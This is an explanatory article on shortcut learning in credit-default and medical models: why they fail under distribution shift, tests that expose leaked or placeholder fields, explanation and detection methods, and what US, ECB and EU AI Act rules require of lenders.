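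Most of the drop in accuracy on the home-equity data probably has nothing to do with shortcuts. Positive cases make up 25.5% of the test records on the training side and 56.9% on the other, so always predicting "negative" is right 74.5% of the time on one side and 43.1% on the other. Eight of the 12 models had exactly these two accuracies, so they may have been giving everyone the same answer. The model with the 22.6-point drop fell from 64.7% to 42.1%, which is worse than always predicting "negative" on both sides. CatBoost fell from 72.7% to 58.2%, so it had learned something useful for the new applicants. The training-side test also has only 278 records.

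*Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts* (2026) also treats this task as *label shift*, a change in how common each outcome is. Across the whole benchmark, accuracy on the training groups and the size of the label shift together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the held-out groups. Under label shift, a lender that knows the new default rate can often correct its predicted risks without changing the model's inputs.

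The benchmark probably overstates ordinary losses in accuracy, because Gardner and colleagues included only data sets with a significant loss. When there was no obvious way to split a data set, they chose the split with the largest loss. Even so, models that did better on the training groups also tended to do better on the held-out groups, with a correlation of 0.81, although the home-equity task is one of the outliers. This extends the pattern Miller and colleagues found for images to tables of records.

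### Newer results for and against

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) compares a model limited to causal variables with a version that uses all the variables. The paper argues that the causal model is optimal in the worst case, but the version with all the variables did even better on patients unlike those in training. The researchers suggest that the non-causal variables contain information that the causal ones don't fully capture.

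Other work reports benefits from using causal ideas less strictly. *CAFE* (2026) builds new features from existing ones, guided by an approximate map of causes. On US census data, it kept 91.4–95.2% of its performance when tested in other states or four years later. In two of three such tests, features built from correlations did worse than the original inputs. This is good evidence against building elaborate features from correlations, but it doesn't show that lenders should remove non-causal inputs, because the original inputs included some.

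*Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) selects inputs that give a low average error and similar errors across environments. It reports better predictions under shift than those from competing selection methods. Because the method judges inputs by measured stability, it can keep a stable proxy that a strictly causal model would drop. A later version of *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) reused Nastl and Hardt's causal labels on six TableShift data sets. Its method tended to keep finding causal features as its models grew, while an ordinary version could stop finding them. Finding causal features may make a model easier to defend, but it doesn't show that the model predicts well.

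Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary training often wins: the available environments may not reveal which features are stable, and the stable ones may predict poorly. They also show when causal knowledge can help. Suppose a lender has many old loans, a few finished loans from a new region, and several candidate sets of stable inputs. It trains a model on each set using the old loans, then uses the new ones to choose or combine the models. In linear regression, this works reliably only if the number of new loans is at least of the order of

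log(number of candidates) / Δ

where Δ is the difference in error between the best candidate and the next. If Δ is 0.01, a few hundred loans might be enough, but if it is 0.0001, the lender would need tens of thousands. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new region is very different.

### Removing a known artefact

These results are compatible with the failures in earlier cases. The held-out groups in the benchmarks are mostly other people whose data was collected in the same way, whereas the −9 codes from the broker's software failed because the collection process changed.

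Nastl and Hardt describe a real example of such a change. Nestor and colleagues (2019) trained models to predict patient deaths using a hospital's records from 2001 and 2002, then tested them on later years. Performance dropped sharply when the hospital changed its record system in 2008, but much less when the researchers combined different fields for the same bodily measurement into one. To do this, they had to identify which differences came from the software, but not which measurements cause death.

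A lender can treat its fields the same way. It has good reason to remove a code that its own software produces, even if test accuracy falls somewhat, because the next update may change the code's meaning. It has much less reason to remove a proxy such as the age of the oldest account, because a software update doesn't affect how that age relates to default. Deleting every non-causal field would remove most of a credit file, including useful codes such as FICO's −7 for people who have never paid late.

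### When borrowers can change an input

Account age predicts default less reliably once applicants know that lenders use it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants have an account more than ten years old and default 5% of the time, while the other 500 default 20% of the time. Then 200 of the second group get relatives to add them to old credit card accounts. This doesn't change their finances, so 40 of them (20%) still default. The old-account group now has 700 people and 65 defaults, a rate of 9.3% instead of 5%.

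If a model gives better scores for low debt instead, some applicants will pay off loans before they apply, which lowers their monthly payments and their risk. The invariance assumption covers this kind of change, in which someone alters an input and the outcome responds as it did before. The benchmark results provide little evidence about such changes because the held-out groups are other regions, schools or patients, not people trying to get a better score.

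Choosing causal features is not enough if applicants can change the record without changing the cause. Someone who pays off a bank loan with money borrowed from a cousin still owes the same amount, but the credit file no longer shows the debt. Applicants can also overstate their income. The lender therefore also has to verify causal inputs, especially once refused applicants learn which inputs counted against them.

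Old loans can't show how people will respond to a rule the lender hasn't used yet. After the rule takes effect, the lender can compare applicants whose accounts or debts changed shortly before they applied with applicants who had the same values all along. If the first group defaults more often, the input has become a less reliable sign of risk.

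## What the cases have in common and which tests expose a shortcut

In all of these cases, the shortcut the model learned in training also worked on the test records, so test accuracy did not reveal the problem. How the problem was eventually found varied from case to case.

| Case | What the model used | Why the original test passed | What exposed the problem | Deployed system affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
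| LendingClub defaults | Later payments and the latest credit score | Test rows came from the same finished loan records | The definitions of the fields | No, research only |
| Pneumonia data with missing heart rates | A 0 in place of normal heart rates | Staff had left out normal rates for test patients too | A plot of the model's risk curve | No |
| Subprime mortgages | Credit scores whose meaning depended on loan officers' screening | Screening had barely changed by the test years | Defaults on later loans | Probably: Standard & Poor's revised its own model in 2007 |
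| Accounting fraud | The identity of companies in the training data | Fraud labels from the same cases remained in training | A re-run with the regulator's case numbers | None known |
| BERT on arguments | Telltale words in the answers | Test answers contained similar words | Copies of the items with the claim reversed | No |
| Language models on past events | Remembered outcomes | The training text covered the test period | Events after the training text ended | None known |
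| Deaths from pneumonia | Asthma as a sign of low risk | Test patients with asthma had also received intensive care | Doctors reading a simpler model's rules | No, the project held the model back |
| Chest X-rays | The hospital that took the image | The same hospitals supplied the test images | Separate tests for each hospital | No |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Probably doctors' own orders | Predictions made after those orders counted | A test limited to earlier predictions | Yes, in hundreds of hospitals |

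Only the mortgage and sepsis cases involve models that people used to make decisions, and the diagnosis of a shortcut is also least certain in those two cases. Falling house prices explain much of the mortgage losses, and differences in length of stay distort the sepsis scores. A shortcut is easier to establish with access to the data and code, which Walker had for the accounting-fraud model. Lenders rarely publish either, so the lack of documented shortcuts in credit models in use is weak evidence that such shortcuts are rare.

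### When each kind of error does damage

Information from after the prediction date is no longer available once a model is in use. LendingClub's payment fields are empty when someone applies, so a lender would discover the problem with its first applicants. Similarly, outcomes a language model memorized in training don't help it forecast new events.

Artefacts of how data were recorded can stay predictive for years. The −9 codes in the invented loan file predicted default until a software update, and a network can recognise a hospital's X-rays until the hospital replaces its machines. The wording cues in the argument test are similar, since they came from how people wrote the items. Artefacts are often the easiest problem to fix, because a builder who finds one may be able to recover the true values or collect more balanced examples.

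Shortcuts based on repeated entities cause trouble mainly when the model is applied to new ones. A fraud model that recognises Delphi may continue to flag Delphi correctly, but recognising Delphi doesn't help it find fraud at a company that wasn't in its training data.

Real relationships that change are the hardest to deal with, because there is no faulty field to repair. Subprime borrowers' credit scores, for example, were real. In the asthma case, a hospital could change the relationship by acting on the model's predictions.

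### Tests that need only the existing records

The easiest test is to compare the time each input was last changed with the time the prediction is due. A lender without a log of changes can look at last week's applications and see which fields are still empty. This test would have exposed LendingClub's payment fields. The sepsis model needed an earlier cutoff, the doctor's decision to treat, because the antibiotics were already in the record when the model made its prediction. The test misses placeholder codes, which are in the file from the start, and anything stored in a language model's weights.

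Another test is to fit a model to each input alone and question any that predicts too well. In the invented loan file, a loan officer would find it odd that length of employment had an AUC of at least 0.875, because of the code, when high debt had only 0.75. These small models also show the direction of each effect, so a doctor could have noticed that asthma seemed to protect patients. A fixed cut-off is less reliable, since a limit of 0.95 caught only one of the 31 leaks in the Bondora loans. Builders should also fit models to groups of related inputs, or to information that shouldn't be enough by itself. Models given only a company's name, only the hypothesis or only the hospital all did suspiciously well.

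Removing an input and refitting the model shows how much the test score depends on that input when the others are available. In the invented file, the AUC drops from 0.93 to 0.75 without the code. A large drop doesn't prove that the input is a shortcut, because removing a legitimate input such as recent missed payments could have the same effect. Removing a shortcut can also cause only a small drop if another input reveals the same thing. LendingClub's last payment and interest received both reveal defaults, so a model refitted without one can still use the other. It is safer to remove all the fields that come from the same system, or that staff update at the same stage, then refit.

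A builder can also change one input without changing the model or the other inputs. Suppose an applicant in the invented file has high debt and a −9 for employment. Replacing the −9 with the true length of employment lowers the predicted risk from 91% to 12%, although nothing about the applicant has changed. Researchers tested BERT in much the same way by reversing claims, and the kidney-injury model by shifting blood-test times.

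This test needs no new outcomes, and it works on a model that a lender has bought and can't retrain. But someone has to think of the right change, and some changes produce impossible records. If the builder alters the total interest on a loan but not the payments, for example, the model's response may mean little. The test would also have missed the subprime problem, because a lower credit score should raise the predicted risk, and the test couldn't have shown that the increase was now too small.

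### Tests that need different records

Splitting the data by person or firm, so that none has records in both the training and test sets, would have caught the Delphi problem. But it doesn't expose a shortcut based on a pattern that many people share. The X-ray researchers split their images by patient, and their network could still use the hospital an image came from to make its predictions.

An out-of-time test needs training outcomes that were known by the cut-off date, and later test records as they stood when each prediction was due. If the test used finished records, a LendingClub model that relied on payments made after the prediction was due would still pass. An out-of-time test would have exposed the mortgage models' errors, though these took years to become large. It can't reveal the effect of a change that hasn't happened yet, such as a hospital starting to send asthma patients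 home.

An average over the whole test period can hide a sudden failure. Suppose the broker's software update comes nine months into a test year, and that every month has the same number of loans and defaults. The code rule's recall for the year is 61%, and its AUC is 0.78 instead of 0.875. These figures could look like ordinary drift, but monthly recall is 80% until the update and 5% afterwards. A lender that plots its results by month can see when recall fell and look for what changed then.

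External validation works best when the two institutions differ in the pattern the model relies on, as in the X-ray study. It misses shortcuts based on practices the institutions share, such as the use of chest tubes, and it can wrongly suggest a shortcut when patients or outcome definitions differ.

A lender may struggle to get a competitor's loan files, but it can train the model without one of its own brokers, branches or regions at a time, then test it on the loans left out. This test wouldn't reveal an error in software that every branch uses.

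### Varying how much a model knows about age

Refitting without an input is harder when the input is part of an image. A chest X-ray contains information about the patient's age that nobody can simply delete. Age also affects the risk of many diseases, so a model that uses it isn't necessarily wrong. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this situation in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They count the use of age as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its accuracy. This definition is based on differences between patients rather than failure on new data.

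Their main networks detected fluid around the lungs. Each network turns an X-ray into a list of numbers, and the researchers attached two outputs to that list, one for the disease and one for age. Training adjusted the shared part of the network using

gradient of the disease error + α × gradient of the age error

A positive α pushes the network to keep information about age, and a negative α pushes it to discard that information. The researchers trained 125 networks, using 25 values of α and five random seeds for each.

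The researchers then measured how much information about age each network had encoded by freezing it and fitting a simple linear model to estimate age from its list of numbers. A network trained only to predict age was off by 6.4 years on average, while guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years. Ordinary disease networks had an error of about 12 years, so they had picked up some information about age without being trained to.

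To measure unfairness, the researchers calculated how steeply the true and false positive rates changed with patients' age. A score of 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 10% per decade of life. If networks that know less about age are also fairer, the rank correlation between age error and unfairness is negative. They repeated the test after dropping selected patients to widen or close the age gap between people with and without the disease:

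| Training data | Average age gap | Correlation of age error with unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | close to 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The test responded as it should when the researchers strengthened or removed a shortcut. Average AUC, the ordinary accuracy measure, gave the opposite impression. It was higher with the biased data (0.901) than with the original data (0.882) because age had become a better clue to the diagnosis.

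Being able to estimate a patient's age did not mean that a network used it unfairly. Among networks that could estimate age to within about nine years, the average unfairness score was 0.0016 for those trained on balanced data and 0.0384 for those trained on biased data.

Brown and colleagues found a clearer shortcut in networks that detect an enlarged heart. Networks that encoded more information about whether a patient was Black or white were less fair. The correlation was 0.47, which is positive because the researchers measured accuracy instead of error. Some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original, so the shortcut had not improved accuracy.

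Brown and colleagues' last example was a skin-disease model that often missed acne in older patients. People with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, and the model encoded age strongly, so a shortcut seemed likely. But the correlation was −0.18, with a p-value of 0.075, and they conclude that shortcut learning doesn't appear to be the cause. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the correlation is close to the −0.22 that they counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data. The main difference may be that the acne result missed the significance threshold.

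A lender with a neural network could use the broker or branch in place of age. The version with α doesn't work for logistic regression or boosted trees because they have no shared list of numbers to adjust, but the lender could still resample its loans. Both versions require the lender to suspect the attribute first and to have a record of it for every borrower. The test also doesn't measure how much damage a shortcut does, only whether one is present.

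### Explanations when nobody suspects a shortcut

Explanation methods are meant to help builders who don't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds on image networks. *Feature attribution* highlights the parts of an image that affected the prediction. *Concept activation* measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. *Training point ranking* lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

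The researchers planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For instance, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child before puberty. Other shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on a shortcut, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many moved to the shortcut's class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% moved and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for any of the shortcuts. This test also changes one input and holds the rest fixed.

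When the researchers already knew about the tag and gave the network tagged images, feature attribution usually highlighted the tag, but it did so even for networks that ignored it. The researchers scored each attribution map by its similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. With the simplest attribution method and the dog photographs, maps from networks that relied on the tag scored 0.71 and maps from networks that ignored it scored 0.76, so a builder couldn't tell from these maps which network relied on the tag. None of the attribution methods reliably detected the blurred background.

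Concept activation gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it didn't detect the blur. Users also have no reason to test for a tag unless they already suspect one.

Adebayo and colleagues imitated a builder who doesn't suspect a shortcut. They compared explanations from networks that had learned the shortcut with explanations from normal networks, using images without it. They conclude that the explanations gave no reliable warning, but the feature-attribution results are less clear. When the shortcut was a tag, three of the four methods gave maps with similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42 between the two networks, which the paper's scale treats as weak. A builder would still have trouble using this difference, because there is usually no normal network for comparison and a difference between maps doesn't identify its cause.

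They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
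| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the spurious network. Feature attribution and concept activation lowered the rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale and might not stop anyone from using the model. With a warning, only participants who saw concept activation rejected the network.

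*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. Its subtitle suggests that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and the paper proposes a way to compare all types of explanation method on that task.

Adebayo and colleagues tested only image networks, so their results don't settle what happens with loan files, where every input has a name. The earlier cases give mixed evidence. Doctors spotted the asthma rule without looking for it, but the LendingClub researchers saw the latest credit score at the top of their ranking and didn't treat it as a warning.

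### Automatic detection

Several newer methods try to find shortcuts that no one has named in advance. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for series of measurements, such as heartbeats or share prices. To create a shortcut, the researchers added a spike to the first point of every training series in one class and left the test data unchanged. In one data set, the spike reduced a network's test accuracy from 90% to 49%. It had a clear effect in 24 of the 40 data sets tested.

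Their method looks for a single point that dominates the network's decisions. For each point t, δₜ is the size of the average gradient of the error across all series in a class, which shows how sensitive the network is to that point. The score is

largest δₜ / sum of all δₜ

If a series has 60 points and they all matter equally, the score is about 0.017. The researchers reported a shortcut whenever the score exceeded 0.15. This threshold detected 19 of the 24 planted spikes, with no false alarms on the original data.

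The method may have raised no false alarms partly because of the chosen threshold, as the highest score on the original data was 0.146. In the only financial data set, it flagged both classes and gave the higher score to the class without the spike. The method was also designed to find shortcuts at a single point. In a loan file, a legitimate input such as recent missed payments could dominate just as a shortcut would, while leakage spread over 30 fields might not stand out.

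*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) starts from a model's mistakes. It collects held-out records from different classes that the model puts in the same class, such as images of waterbirds and of land birds mistaken for them. Features that the misclassified land bird images share with the waterbird images, such as a watery background, probably don't define a waterbird. The method finds such features in the network's internal representations and retrains its last layer not to rely on them. It doesn't need labels for the background, but the held-out data must be varied enough to include exceptions to the shortcut.

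The method transfers poorly to credit. A photograph shows either a waterbird or a land bird, but two borrowers with identical files can have different outcomes because one later loses a job. Even the best possible default model gives some defaulters and some payers the same prediction, and it may do so because they all have high debt, which is a legitimate reason to predict a higher risk. The method could therefore treat a real cause of default as a shortcut.

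Other work focuses on diagnosing shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2026) alters both training and test data and studies how a classifier's scores respond, instead of looking only at its error rate. Its examples are speaker verification and fake voice detection. *ShortKit-ML* combines several detection methods for medical images in one toolkit. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) measures how much individual neurons depend on spurious features. It finds that networks only partly separate these features from the others, so there may be no single part that a builder can remove.

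### What the rules require of lenders

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk from US bank regulators, with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance mentions out-of-sample and out-of-time tests only as examples of what testing "may include", and the examples don't include testing on another institution's data.

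The US guidance isn't binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a bank's use of a language model to predict defaults.

Its other advice relevant to shortcuts includes assessing the quality and relevance of the data, comparing predictions with real outcomes, and monitoring whether changes in clients or data affect performance. It applies the same principles to models that banks buy, but notes that the seller may withhold the code and data. In that case a bank can't refit the model, but it can still change the inputs and test the model on its own later loans.

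Banks in the euro area need the European Central Bank's permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The ECB (2026) guide to internal models explains how the ECB applies the relevant law. The ECB added a section on machine learning in July 2025, and the current version dates from June 2026.

This section comes closest to requiring a test on data from another period. It says a bank's validators should pay particular attention to a machine-learning model's performance on out-of-sample and out-of-time data. The out-of-sample data must be independent of the data used to fit the model and choose its settings. A random sample can meet that condition, but it can't replace the later data. The paragraph doesn't call for records from another bank.

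The ECB also expects validators to check how stable the results are across different settings and random variation in training, which could reveal some of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues measured. It expects banks to examine how their data treat missing values, which could turn up codes like −9. But the guide doesn't count logistic regression as machine learning, so these expectations don't apply to it. Logistic regression can still learn a placeholder code or a leaked field, and Epic's first sepsis model was a logistic regression. The guide describes how the ECB interprets existing law and doesn't create new legal duties.

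The EU's AI Act covers decisions about individual borrowers more directly. It classes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, according to the trade body Leaseurope. A model that scores only companies doesn't fall into this category. The duties for high-risk credit systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The ECB notes that the Act could also affect banks' capital models, because banks must use the same risk estimates when they assess borrowers.

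Article 10 of the Act, in its original 2024 version, requires test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The data must also take account of the place and setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. That could give a lender reason to test a model separately on data from a new region, but the article doesn't require an out-of-time test or external validation. A random sample of last year's loans might well represent next year's applicants in age, income and region and still contain the −9 codes from the broker's old software.
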